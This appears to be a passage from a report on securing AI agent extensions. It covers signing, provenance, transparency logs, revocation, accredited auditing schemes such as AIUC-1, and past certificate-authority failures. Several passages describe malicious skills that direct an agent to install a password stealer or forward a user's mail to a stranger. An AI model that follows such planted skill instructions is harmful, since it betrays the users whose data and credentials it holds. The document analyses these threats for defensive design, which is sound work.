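A publisher who signs with an ordinary private key has to protect that key for as long as users trust it. If someone steals the key, every signature made with it becomes suspect. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) says that most teams facing this burden don't sign their work. Individual authors of small skills are even less likely to have a secure place to keep a key.

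Sigstore, a free open-source project that OpenSSF supports, lets publishers sign with an account they already have. Sigstore calls this "keyless" signing, although it briefly uses a key.

1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys in the computer's memory.
2. The publisher logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which returns a token, a short digital statement confirming the account. An automated process on GitHub can obtain its own token without a person logging in.
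3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that links the new public key to the account. The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.
4. The program signs the skill and destroys the private key.
5. It sends the skill's digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a public transparency log, which records them with the time.

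An attacker who breaks into the publisher's computer a month after signing will find no signing key to steal. The certificate will have expired, but the signature remains usable because the log entry shows that the publisher signed during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid.

The user's program checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. It must also check that the right account signed the skill, and only the user can specify which account that is. Both of ClawHub's *Weather* skills could have valid Sigstore signatures, so a user who wants Steinberger's has to name his account. Sigstore's *Threat Model* recommends a written policy that states which accounts may sign which items and which login providers the organisation accepts.

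Sigstore moves some of the risk from the signing key to the publisher's account. Anyone who takes over that account can sign as the publisher, and Sigstore will issue a certificate as usual. According to its documentation, Sigstore recommends two-factor login but cannot check whether an account uses it.

OMS works with either kind of signing, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the Sigstore method as the default for models. NVIDIA signs skills with its own certificate, and its verification instructions don't involve a public log. If someone copied NVIDIA's signing key, users following those instructions would accept the thief's signatures, and NVIDIA would have no log to check for them.

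### What build provenance adds

A signature identifies the signer, but it doesn't show where the signed files came from. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework for protecting how software is made, defines a record of this called build provenance. The record is a statement that a particular builder, usually an automated service, produced an item by running a particular process on particular inputs. SLSA divides it into the definition of the build and the details of one run, such as the builder's identity and the start and finish times.

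Red Hat has applied the idea to agent cards, the documents that describe AI agents to other agents. An automated process on GitHub signs each card through Sigstore and attaches a record of the source repository, the commit (the exact saved version of the source), and the name of the process that produced the card.

With the same record, a reviewer who had read a skill's source at one commit could confirm that the published folder came from that commit and not a later one. This matters most when a skill includes a compiled program, which is hard for a person to read. For a folder of prose such as *Weather*, the build is little more than copying files, so the record would add only the repository and the commit.

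Provenance could still expose an impostor. For a fake Paperclip skill, it would have named the attacker's GitHub organisation, but the user would have had to know the real organisation's name and notice the difference.

The provenance record is also only as reliable as the builder that writes it, and according to SLSA, there is "no option but to trust the builder". An attacker who controls the build service can make it produce harmful files and a false record of their origin. For this reason, SLSA has several levels and includes guidance on securing builders at level 3 and above.

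Gradual adoption can weaken these checks, as it does in Red Hat's system. Once a team turns on enforcement, the system refuses cards whose signature fails verification but still accepts unsigned cards so that older ones keep working. An attacker who could replace a card could apparently avoid the check by leaving the signature off. A registry that introduced signing for skills would need to record which publishers always sign, or set a date after which it refused unsigned skills.

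### How a transparency log works

Rekor and similar logs arrange their entries in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, which makes changes to old entries detectable. Users therefore don't have to rely entirely on the log operator's word. Web browsers already use logs of this kind to check website certificates.

A log with eight entries, for example, computes a digest of each entry, joins neighbouring digests in pairs and computes a digest of each pair. It repeats this until one digest remains, called the root, which the operator signs and publishes. Changing any entry would change every digest computed from it, including the root.

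Suppose entry 3 records a signature on a weather skill, and a user wants proof that the log contains it. The log sends three digests: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The user's program uses these digests to check that entry 3 is in the log.

1. It computes the digest of entry 3.
2. It combines that with the digest of entry 4, which gives the digest for entries 3 and 4.
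3. It combines the result with the digest for entries 1 and 2, which gives the digest for entries 1 to 4.
4. It combines that with the digest for entries 5 to 8, which gives the root.

If the result matches the root the operator signed, entry 3 is in the log, and the user did not have to download the other seven entries.

Each level added to the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold and adds one digest to the proof, so a log with *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* digests per proof. The proof above took three because the log had eight entries, and eight is 2³. A million is slightly less than 2²⁰, so proving one entry among a million takes about 20 digests. SHA-256, a common method, produces 32-byte digests, which makes the proof 640 bytes. A log could hold an entry for each of the million skills on skills.sh, and a user could check any one of them by downloading less than a kilobyte.

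A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. Independent monitors can request these proofs and compare the roots they receive. That lets them catch an operator that deletes an entry or shows different histories to different people.

Publishers can also use a log to discover that someone is signing in their name. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes the firm's work on rekor-monitor, a program that checks Rekor for new entries under a chosen identity. If a thief used Steinberger's account to sign a skill through Sigstore, the log would contain an entry Steinberger hadn't made, and an alert could reach him long before a victim noticed stolen passwords.

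A log cannot stop anyone from adding a harmful skill. It accepts an entry made with a stolen identity as readily as a legitimate one, and Trail of Bits warns that most of the benefit disappears if nobody watches for new entries. Sigstore's *Security model* leaves this monitoring to the owners of the identities.

A monitor also finds only what its owner has configured it to look for. According to Sigstore's documentation, rekor-monitor matches identities exactly, and support for broader patterns is planned. If the Paperclip impostor had signed the fake skills under its own GitHub organisation, a monitor set to the real organisation's name would have raised no alert.

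### Tying a publisher to a name

Most users know a publisher by name, not by a key or certificate, so some systems make publishers prove they are entitled to the name they use. The official MCP registry, for example, ties each server's name to a GitHub account or web domain, so a stranger can't publish under a bank's domain without gaining control of it.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) applies the same idea to agents. It joined the Linux Foundation in November 2026, and eleven organisations now take part, including GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Salesforce. According to It's FOSS, an operator first proves that it controls a domain, then ANS issues certificates for the agent and enters the registration in a public log. Each version of an agent has its own name, such as ans://v1.4.2.travel.example.com. A service that receives a request from the agent can check that the registration exists, that nobody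 has revoked it and that the agent holds the matching key.

ANS covers agents, not the extensions they load. Giving each version its own name would suit extensions, because a user could trust version 1.4.2 of a skill without automatically trusting 1.4.3. But ANS establishes only an agent's identity, and platforms have to add the check themselves.

Neither scheme stops an attacker from registering a lookalike of a well-known domain and truthfully proving control of it. Schemes that depend on domains are also harder for small authors to use, since many have a GitHub account but no domain. The MCP registry is fairer to them because it accepts either.

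Whoever runs a naming system can also decide who keeps a name. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, holds three of the five seats on ANS's first steering committee. The project must hold an election within 12 months, after which no company may hold half the seats or more.

### Withdrawing trust after release

A signature stays mathematically valid even if the signed skill turns out to be harmful, so somebody has to announce that users should no longer trust it. The right announcement depends on what went wrong.

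If someone steals a signing key, its owner has to revoke it. That could also invalidate years of legitimate releases, so the revocation notice should include the time of the theft. Suppose an author signed a weather skill in March and a thief copied the key on 10 July. Users could keep the March version and reject anything signed after 10 July. The thief could backdate a signature, so users need a reliable record of signing times, which a transparency log provides. Sigstore handles the keys of its own services this way.

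NVIDIA's instructions for checking a skill use the folder, the signature and the root certificate, but no list of revoked keys, so the check won't detect a key that NVIDIA has revoked. Sigstore largely avoids this problem for publishers because their keys exist only for a moment, but it still needs a way to withdraw trust from a bad skill.

If one release is faulty or malicious, the registry or the publisher can put its digest on a blocklist. Sigstore suggests that this may be enough for a small organisation that accepts software from a single signer. The blocklist stops only that exact release, so an attacker can get around it by changing one space, which changes the digest, and publishing the skill again.

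Revoking the publisher covers every version, including future ones, and suits deliberate attacks. It would be unfair to an honest author whose account was stolen, unless it applied only to releases after the theft.

None of these measures protects users whose software doesn't check for them. Removing the fake Paperclip skills from skills.sh didn't affect installed copies. A digest check would have passed them because the files had not changed since installation.

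The agent's software would have to compare each installed skill with a current revocation list, ideally every time it loads the skill. The list needs a signature so that an attacker can't remove entries, and a date so that an attacker can't keep supplying an old copy. Sigstore distributes its own keys through The Update Framework, which detects outdated copies.

The software also needs a rule for when it can't reach the list. If it refused to load any skill, a network fault would stop people's work. If it loaded everything, an attacker could defeat revocation by blocking the connection. One compromise is to accept a list up to a day old for most skills, but require a fresh one for skills that can spend money or read passwords.

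### Attaching an auditor's conclusion

A harmful skill can have genuine signatures and provenance. Suppose the Paperclip impostor had signed its altered skills through Sigstore on 11 July and attached accurate build provenance. A careful user who checked both would have got these answers.

| Question | Evidence | Answer for the fake Paperclip skill |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed it? | Signature and certificate | The attacker's GitHub organisation |
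| Has the content changed since then? | Digests of the files | No |
| How did the publisher build it? | Build provenance | From a named commit in the attacker's repository |
| Is it safe? | None of the above | No, it leads the agent to install a program that steals passwords |

The first three answers are all true, but none of them would have protected the user. NVIDIA makes the same distinction in its documentation, where scanning checks whether content appears safe and signing confirms whether users have received the content that NVIDIA reviewed. Only examining the skill can address its safety, but the examiner can use a signature to tie the conclusion to the exact content examined.

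OMS signatures and SLSA provenance already use a format for this called in-toto, a standard layout for signed claims about software. As an example from SLSA shows, each claim contains its subject's name and digest, the type of claim and the details. An auditor's statement about a weather skill might contain the following.

| Part of the statement | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Subject | The skill's name and version, and a digest of the whole folder |
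| Type of claim | A security audit against a named version of a published standard |
| Details | The auditor, the date, what the auditor tested and left out, the result, and a digest of the full report |

The auditor would sign this statement with its own key or through Sigstore. Before loading the skill, the user's software would compute the folder's digest, compare it with the one in the statement and check that the signature came from an auditor the user trusts.

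The auditor and the user must compute the folder's digest in the same way. securesign's *Model Transparency*, a version of the OMS tool, has a command that computes a single digest for a folder and skips the same files as the signing command. Gen's Skill ID serves the same purpose but uses its own method, so the two digests may differ for identical folders. An audit standard would have to choose one method.

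An audit usually comes after the publisher has signed the skill. If the auditor then puts its statement in the skill's folder, a strict signature check will treat the statement as an unsigned file and fail. If the publisher's signature covered a file of audit results, every new result would break the signature. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, Red Hat developer Ralph Bean (posting as ralphbean) argued that each later audit or scan result should have its own signature and that the original signature should not cover it.

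Bean's *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named* follows a model from its maker to a company that uses it. The maker signs the model, a public registry adds a signature, the company's security team adds the result of its checks, and a quality team adds test results. Each statement refers to the same digest of the model. Before the model runs, the company's software checks that the required statements are present. A skill's publisher, an auditor and an employer could add statements about the skill in the same way.

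The OMS tool doesn't fully support this yet. In *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, Bean (2025) proposed leaving such files out of the signature by default. In April 2026 the proposal was still a draft, on hold while the project considered a more general rule. Until the tool changes, an auditor's statement is safest outside the folder, for example in the registry, where the user's software can find it by the skill's digest. Users could then keep the strict check.

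Separate statements also make it easy to hide failed audits. A publisher that received one pass and two failures could show users only the pass. Users can insist on seeing a statement from a particular auditor, but they can't know about a failure that nobody shows them. If auditors entered every result in a public log, anyone could find all the results for a skill by looking up its digest.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on logs for such statements. The group is called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). In its design, someone signs a statement and submits it to a log service, which returns a compact proof, called a receipt, that the log contains the statement. A related standard from July 2026 lets people sign a digest of a document, such as a scan result, instead of the document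 itself. An auditor could use it to commit to a confidential report without publishing it.

SCITT doesn't appear to have been applied to agent extensions. The IETF (2026) slides for the group's July meeting propose using it for records of agents' actions, inventories of AI model components, and software compliance messages, but not for skills, plugins or MCP servers. They also report a test in which two independent log services accepted the same signed statement and both receipts passed verification. If that worked for audit statements, users would not have to rely on a single log operator.

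The group had finished its main documents and in July was deciding whether to wind down, take on new work or keep a list of how others use its standards. Its charter excludes defining what the statements contain, so someone else would have to write the format for a skill audit.

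## Accredited reviewers: the App Defense Alliance and AIUC-1

A signed audit statement helps only if users have a reason to trust the auditor. Two working schemes try to provide that reason by approving outside reviewers, who test products against a published standard. The App Defense Alliance covers mobile, web and cloud apps, and AIUC-1 covers AI agents. Neither certifies individual skills, but both specify which products need a review, who may carry it out and when the result expires.

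### From a Google programme to a shared standard

The App Defense Alliance began as a Google programme. Leviathan Security, a testing company, says it was one of the alliance's three original laboratories, which date from 2019. The alliance now belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, and Google, Meta and Microsoft back it. Its chair works at Meta and its vice chair at Google. It released version 1.0 of its current standard in October 2024, and more than 60 security experts helped, according to Bly (2024), in *App Defense Alliance Announces Release of New Security Standard ADA ASA v1.0*.

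The mobile assessment uses requirements from OWASP's standard for mobile apps. An app must meet every requirement that applies to it, and its certificate lasts a year, according to the App Defense Alliance's *MASA Requirements*. In May 2026 the alliance opened a public directory of certified mobile apps, which started with 45 entries. There are eight authorised laboratories according to the Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026), but 11 according to DEKRA, which is one of them.

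The cloud assessment, known as CASA, matters more to agents because Google requires it of many apps that read people's mail and files.

### One developer's route through the cloud assessment

Suppose a developer runs a small web app that reads booking confirmations in users' Gmail accounts and shows the weather for their upcoming trips. To read mail, the app needs a "restricted scope", Google's term for a permission to access especially sensitive data. Google's *Security Assessment* requires any app that requests a restricted scope to pass an assessment every year.

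The rules cover certain permissions for Gmail, Drive, Fit and Chat, according to Leviathan Security's *Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA)*. Apps for personal use, test versions and apps used only within a company are exempt. Because the rules depend on the access an app requests, a weather app that never asks for a user's mail is also exempt, even if it is badly written.

The developer then goes through these steps.

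1. The developer submits a working version to Google. Google tries each feature and checks that the app needs every permission it requests, according to Nango, which publishes a guide to the process. This can catch excess access before a laboratory is involved.
2. Google asks for the assessment and sets the level.
3. The developer hires an authorised laboratory.
4. The developer or the laboratory tests the app, depending on the level, and the developer fixes what the tests find.
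5. The laboratory sends Google a letter of validation. Google removes the app's "unverified" warning and lets any number of people use it.

The App Defense Alliance has three assurance levels. Its *ASA WG* defines the first two, and TrustCB, the body that certifies products at the highest level, describes the third.

| Level | Who tests the app | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | The developer, without outside review | Low-risk products |
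| AL1 | The developer, and a laboratory reviews the results | Medium-risk products |
| AL2 | A laboratory | High-risk products |

Google doesn't accept AL0 for restricted scopes. It chooses between AL1 and AL2 based on the number of users, the permissions requested and other signals, but its page gives no thresholds. Once an app reaches AL2, it stays at that level in later years.

The tests come from another OWASP standard, for web applications, and cover areas such as passwords and login sessions. The alliance cut the list from 134 requirements to 73 in 2023 and made all 73 compulsory, according to its *Update 03-29-2023* (2023). An older description of the scheme, the alliance's *Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA)*, limits the assessment to parts of the app that outsiders can reach and excludes the servers' internal communications. When inbox.dog, a small Gmail app, went through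 the process, the whole application had to be scanned with ZAP, a free program that probes a running website for weaknesses, and every finding had to be fixed.

These tests show whether a stranger could break into the app. They are much less suited to exposing a dishonest developer, whose app could have excellent login security and still misuse the mail it collects. An assessment of skills would also need to check for dishonest developers, since many of the worst skills came from publishers who meant harm.

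Leviathan Security says the process usually takes two to six weeks. A developer whose app fails gets a list of faults, and the company tests the fixes at no extra charge. According to inbox.dog, the app can have no more than 100 users until it passes, and those users see a warning screen. The developer can keep working on the app during this time, while the cap limits how many people the app could harm.

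Google's *Annual Recertification* requires a full assessment every 12 months, even if the app hasn't changed, but it does not require a new test when the app changes during the year. The fake Paperclip skills turned malicious within six days of appearing on skills.sh, a change that a yearly test would almost certainly have missed.

### The cost to small developers

Until May 2024, some developers could meet Google's requirement with a free scan that they ran themselves. After Google ended that option, a developer who had received the notice asked in a public forum whether everyone now had to pay, and how much (D'Mello (2024), in *Casa verification*). Laboratories set their own prices. The App Defense Alliance tells developers who start an assessment voluntarily to ask a laboratory for a quote.

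The alliance's supporters reply that a common standard saves money, because developers often pay for a separate certification on each platform. Google also offers an "accelerator" that skips checks already covered by a company's other certificates. The common standard helps companies that sell on several platforms, and the accelerator helps those that have been audited before. A developer who gives away one Gmail app benefits from neither and still has to pay every year.

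Free self-assessment solves the cost problem but provides little evidence. Bishop Fox's *Cloud Application Security Assessment*, a self-assessment form from one of the alliance's laboratories, has 15 questions and takes 15 minutes. Dishonest developers could give false answers, though careless ones might learn something from the form. The alliance argues that laboratories should spend their time on the riskiest products, which is reasonable as long as the lowest level is limited to products that can do little damage.

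AL1 is a compromise. In 2024, developers in the equivalent tier uploaded their scanner's settings along with its results, according to the App Defense Alliance's *Complete your CASA*. The reviewer can check the settings to see whether the difficult tests were switched off, but still has to trust that the developer scanned the real app and not a cleaner copy.

### Who checks the laboratories

A laboratory can seek accreditation from a body that assesses laboratories. NowSecure, which tests mobile apps for the alliance, is accredited by the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. The accreditation covers only NowSecure's tests against OWASP's mobile standard.

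Accreditation also expires. In September 2024, ANAB, a US accreditation body, accredited another laboratory, Palindrome Technologies, for two years. ANAB's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026) lists the web application tests that Palindrome may perform as an accredited tester, with the standard for each.

At AL2, the alliance has the laboratory test the app and send its results to TrustCB, which decides whether to certify it. A laboratory that wanted to please a client would therefore have to get a second organisation to accept a weak result.

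### AIUC-1, a standard for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, owns AIUC-1 and launched it in 2025. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that the company has raised $40 million. In July 2026 AIUC sent the full text of the standard to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, as a supplement to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*. That version has 51 active requirements in six areas.

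| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data an agent can reach, according to its task |
| Security | 10 | Test the agent against hostile inputs |
| Safety | 12 | Have outside experts test for harmful outputs every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from using tools in unauthorised ways |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does |
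| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks |

An accredited auditor examines the agent's code, settings and logs. AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of test prompts, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. It repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the full assessment takes place every year.

Schellman, an accounting firm that specialises in cybersecurity, became the first authorised auditor in February (Schellman, 2026). Sensiba, another accounting firm, lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as authorised auditors too. BSI offers the audit of a company's policies and controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

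Companies with AIUC-1 certificates include UiPath, which sells software for automating office work; ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents; and Fieldguide, whose agents help auditors (Fieldguide, 2026). BlackLine, which makes accounting software, was certified in November (Bramwell, 2026). UiPath and Fieldguide have other ties to the scheme, since UiPath contributed to the standard and Fieldguide's platform supports AIUC-1 audits. UiPath's agents went through more than 2,000 test scenarios and ElevenLabs' through more than 5,000, but those totals mean little without the number of failures.

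AIUC accredits the auditors itself. Sensiba received provisional approval in the summer of 2026, then audited Cresta, a customer-service company, while AIUC watched. It announced full accreditation in November (Sensiba (2026)). Watching an auditor carry out a real audit is a sensible test of competence, but no outside body appears to check AIUC's judgement in the same way. By contrast, bodies that audit how companies manage AI must themselves meet a separate international standard, as BSI explains.

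AIUC-1 gained some outside support in October 2026, when the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) partnered with AIUC, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The two now offer AIUC-1 together with SOC 2, the accountants' established report on how a service company protects data (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026).

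### What AIUC-1 asks about skills and MCP servers

AIUC-1 mentions extensions mostly as examples. It divides its controls into those a company should have and those it may add, and under the first kind it suggests restricting an agent to approved MCP servers and tool functions. It doesn't specify what approval must involve, so a company could apparently meet the control with a list of servers that nobody had examined.

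Skills come up only among the optional controls, which an agent doesn't have to meet to earn a certificate. A company may scan "hooks, skills and rules" for hidden instructions or unauthorised behaviour. It may also watch for changes to an MCP server's tool definitions after approving them, much as OpenAI does for its plugin directory.

The requirement to investigate suppliers before using them covers companies that provide AI models but doesn't mention extension publishers. The list of changes that need formal approval names the model, the agent's main instructions, its guardrails and the user's workflow. Adding a skill might fall under a general clause about changes that materially affect performance, but a malicious skill need not affect performance.

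The quarterly tests offer some indirect protection. Outside experts must try to make the agent misuse its tools, and they might notice a harmful extension if one is loaded at the time. But an extension installed the day after a test would go untested for up to three months.

AIUC is stricter in its advice to the Financial Stability Board, where it recommends that banks reassess an agent whenever its tools or connected systems change, and warns that certificates held by a supplier don't show that a particular installation is safe. If AIUC-1 applied the same advice to extensions, it would require companies to list every skill and MCP server in the certified agent and review each addition.

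### Insurance as a reason to be strict

AIUC sells insurance for agents as well as certifying them. In February 2026 ElevenLabs became the first company with a policy that depended on an AIUC-1 certificate (AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026)). Insurers use the test results to estimate how often and how badly an agent fails, which they need to know before they can offer cover. The policy can pay out if, for example, a voice agent gives a customer false information.

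This arrangement also draws the most criticism. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Each certificate brings in business, so AIUC has a reason to make passing easy. Companies also choose their own auditor, and because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", they decide which agent to submit.

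AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost it money. This incentive is real, and registries and security firms don't have it when they pass a skill, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear. In its announcement about ElevenLabs, AIUC says "leading insurers" offer the policy and doesn't give its own share. The incentive is also weaker because AIUC earns income from certificates immediately, while claims may come years later. If outside insurers carry most of the risk, they have good reason to examine the tests themselves, which would be a useful check on AIUC.

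PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports a different complaint from some people in the insurance industry, who consider warnings about uninsured AI risks, including AIUC's, overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani responded that businesses can't adopt AI until someone has measured and managed the risk. That explains why customers want the product, but doesn't show whether the warnings are exaggerated.

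AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few testing providers can produce "correlated false confidence". This warning applies to AIUC-1 too, because AIUC conducts the technical evaluations for every certificate.

An unpaid skill author is unlikely to buy insurance, but the companies that use skills might. Their insurers could offer a lower premium to those that load only audited extensions. The cost of an audit would then fall on the businesses that stand to lose money if an extension causes harm.

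### An app, an agent and a page of text

Both schemes depend on a product owner who can afford a review and respond to its findings. A skill may have no such owner if it is a single page that someone wrote in an evening and gave away.

| | Alliance's cloud assessment | AIUC-1 | A one-page skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer examines | The parts of an app that outsiders can reach | An agent's code, settings, logs and behaviour | Instructions that an agent will follow |
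| Who answers the findings | The app's developer | The company that offers the agent | Perhaps one unpaid author |
| When the review is repeated | Every year | Technical tests every quarter, full assessment every year | No general rule |

Reading the page takes much less time than testing an app. But the page's effects depend on the agent that loads it, so a reviewer has to decide which agents to test it with and what access to give them. An AIUC-1 auditor's task is easier in this respect because the agent and its settings are already fixed.

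### Triggers, levels, laboratories and expiry

Google's trigger works because Google can withhold an app's access to Gmail. Some MCP servers already fall under the same rule. If a company runs a server that lets the public connect Gmail accounts to agents, that server is an app requesting a restricted scope. If each user runs a private copy with their own Google credentials, the exemption for personal use may apply.

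A skill usually doesn't set off the trigger. If a user has already connected an agent to Gmail, a skill can instruct the agent to forward every booking confirmation to a stranger, and the agent needs no new permission to do it. Google would see an approved agent using access the user had granted. The agent's own software would have to apply the trigger to skills, by blocking unreviewed ones from using the mail connection. A registry could also apply it to the access a skill declares, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest such declarations are unreliable.

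The alliance's levels would suit extensions well, because a million skills can't all have a laboratory test. An automated scan might be enough for a skill that needs no private data, while one that handles passwords or payments would go to an outside tester. The number of users should count too, as it does at Google, so that a skill moves up a level when it becomes popular. Even a skill that contains no code should get the lowest level only if the agent's software keeps it away from mail, files and money.

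Approved laboratories would give users several auditors to choose from and a way to remove a bad one, but their capacity would be limited. If eight laboratories each completed ten assessments a week, they would finish 4,160 in a year, about 0.4% of the skills on skills.sh, and every update would add to the queue. Accreditation bodies would also need a published method for testing skills before they could judge whether a laboratory follows it correctly. The alliance may eventually supply one, since it is developing evaluations for "AI tools and agents" (App Defense Alliance).

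Expiry is the easiest part to adopt, but a year is too long to leave a skill unchecked when its publisher can edit it at any time. A digest in the audit statement would expose edits to the folder, but the audit would still need an expiry date because linked pages can change and new kinds of attack can appear afterward. AIUC-1's quarterly testing is a better model for skills with those risks than the alliance's annual schedule.

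## Certificate authorities: auditing the operator instead of each item

A few laboratories can't test a million skills. An auditor could instead examine how a registry checks its extensions, and leave the registry to inspect each one. The web already handles website certificates this way, and three well-documented failures make it possible to judge how well it works.

### How a browser decides to trust a website

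When a browser opens a bank's website, it needs evidence that the site belongs to the bank. A certificate authority supplies that evidence.

1. The site's operator asks an authority for a certificate. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain name, then signs a certificate that links the name to the site's public key. For an "extended validation" certificate, it also checks which organisation runs the site.
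2. The CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers vote on common rules, sets minimum practice. The rules cover the checks, the contents of each certificate and the deadline for revoking a faulty one, which is 24 hours or five days.
3. An outside auditor examines the authority every year, either under WebTrust, a scheme from the accounting profession, or against standards from the European body ETSI. The authority hires and pays the auditor.
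4. Each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities its browser trusts. The browser shows a warning if a site's certificate comes from anyone else.

The auditor examines procedures and samples rather than every certificate. In a WebTrust report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the managers' statement about their controls is fair "in all material respects". Mozilla (2020), which makes the Firefox browser, called audits one of the main mechanisms it relies on to ensure that authorities operate securely.

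According to *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, browsers in 2011 trusted about 600 authorities and accepted a certificate for any website from any of them. Much therefore depends on those audits, because one careless authority could endanger the users of every site.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that also supplied certificates for government services. On 1 November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that its management system met the ETSI standards. The certification was valid for three years, with yearly follow-up audits.

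An intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July, according to *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates. The attackers used one for Google's addresses to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran.

Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, reported that the servers Fox-IT investigated had no antivirus protection, that the public web servers ran outdated software, and that one weak password gave access to every server that issued certificates. Some of these weaknesses may have developed after the 2010 audit. But Prins also notes that another security company, F-Secure, found that someone had broken into DigiNotar's website in May 2009, well before PricewaterhouseCoopers issued its certificate.

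DigiNotar found some of the false certificates itself on 19 July and revoked them, but it missed the Google one and didn't warn Mozilla. The attack became public in late August, after an Iranian user posted in a Google forum about a warning from Chrome.

Mozilla then permanently removed DigiNotar from its list. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons: the company's silence, the unknown number of false certificates, and their use in real attacks. The Dutch telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration effective 14 September, according to Computers & Law (2013), and the company went bankrupt.

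### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

Between 2009 and 2015, staff at Symantec, a much larger authority, issued many test certificates for domains that Symantec didn't control, including some of Google's. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, the audits for the year to November 2015 reported this. They also reported that unauthorised employees could issue certificates, that staff had failed to review system logs, and that audits were missing or invalid for some outside companies that issued certificates under Symantec's authority. Mozilla received the reports and didn't object, and it later decided that it therefore couldn't reasonably act on those findings alone.

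Symantec also let four partner companies approve and issue certificates. In January 2017, a few faulty certificates from one of them, CrossCert in South Korea, came to light, and an investigation then confirmed 127. CrossCert's auditor, the Korean branch of Ernst & Young, had given it clean opinions for the year to June 2016. Symantec's *Issue T* argues that those audits could not have caught the 127 certificates, because CrossCert issued all of them before June 2012 or after June 2016.

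The auditor missed these certificates because of the dates, but the audit had another fault. The auditor first told Symantec that CrossCert hadn't fully disclosed which Symantec authorities it issued certificates under. It later said CrossCert had listed them all but, to save money, had reduced how many the auditor could sample. Symantec stopped accepting that auditor's work. Symantec also admitted that neither it nor its own auditor, KPMG, had noticed that some required partner audits were missing.

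Several browser makers agreed to withdraw trust in Symantec's certificates in stages. Under Mozilla's plan, Firefox would warn website developers from January 2018, reject the older certificates from May, and reject the rest, with some exceptions, from October.

### Entrust, 2024

In March 2024, Ryan Dickson told Entrust that more than ten of its extended validation certificates lacked a required link to the company's statement of its practices. Dickson works on Chrome's list of trusted authorities but was writing in a personal capacity. The company's incident report, *Entrust* (van Brouwershaven, 2024), acknowledged that the fault affected every extended validation certificate issued since a rule change. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) puts the total at about 26,668.

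The missing link posed no obvious danger to users. Entrust therefore declined to revoke the certificates or stop issuing them, and argued that replacing them would burden banks and governments for no benefit. Critics on Mozilla's public fault tracker replied that an authority can't choose which rules to follow, and that Entrust could simply put the link back. Entrust eventually gave way, but it missed the five-day deadline for revocation and had revoked only 55% of the certificates by 1 May. Mozilla described the original faults as relatively minor and said Entrust's response had made them much worse.

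The available audit reports gave little warning. The report on Entrust for the year to February 2023 gives a clean opinion and lists the company's entries on Mozilla's fault tracker under "other matters". It could not have covered the missing link, which affected certificates from September 2023. The report on AffirmTrust (2024), an Entrust brand, gives a clean opinion for the year to February 2024, but it applies general criteria rather than those for extended validation.

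Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments by Entrust. Chrome stopped accepting certificates that Entrust issued after 11 November 2024. Firefox followed at the start of December, according to Cloudflare's *Entrust distrust by major browsers*, and Entrust turned to another authority, SSL.com, to supply its customers. In the discussion *Sectigo acquires Entrust business* (2025), Entrust's Bruce Morton describes how Entrust later transferred certificate issuance to Sectigo, a competitor.

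### What Certificate Transparency exposed

After the DigiNotar attack, nobody could produce a full list of the false certificates because the company's records were incomplete. In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, a debate begun by Schultze (2011), Florian Weimer proposed that Mozilla require authorities to publish every certificate so that website owners could look for false ones. Eddy Nigg of the authority StartCom expected authorities to refuse because publication would reveal their customers.

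Certificate Transparency now provides such a record, in public logs like the ones Sigstore uses for signatures. A log gives each certificate a signed timestamp. If a browser requires that timestamp, an intruder can't use a false certificate without making it public.

Outsiders used the logs to challenge what authorities said about themselves. Symantec claimed that none of its test certificates had left its network, but Mozilla questioned this because some were in the logs. During the Entrust dispute, one critic linked to a newly logged certificate to show that the company was still issuing faulty ones. Another used the logs to name affected customers, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America.

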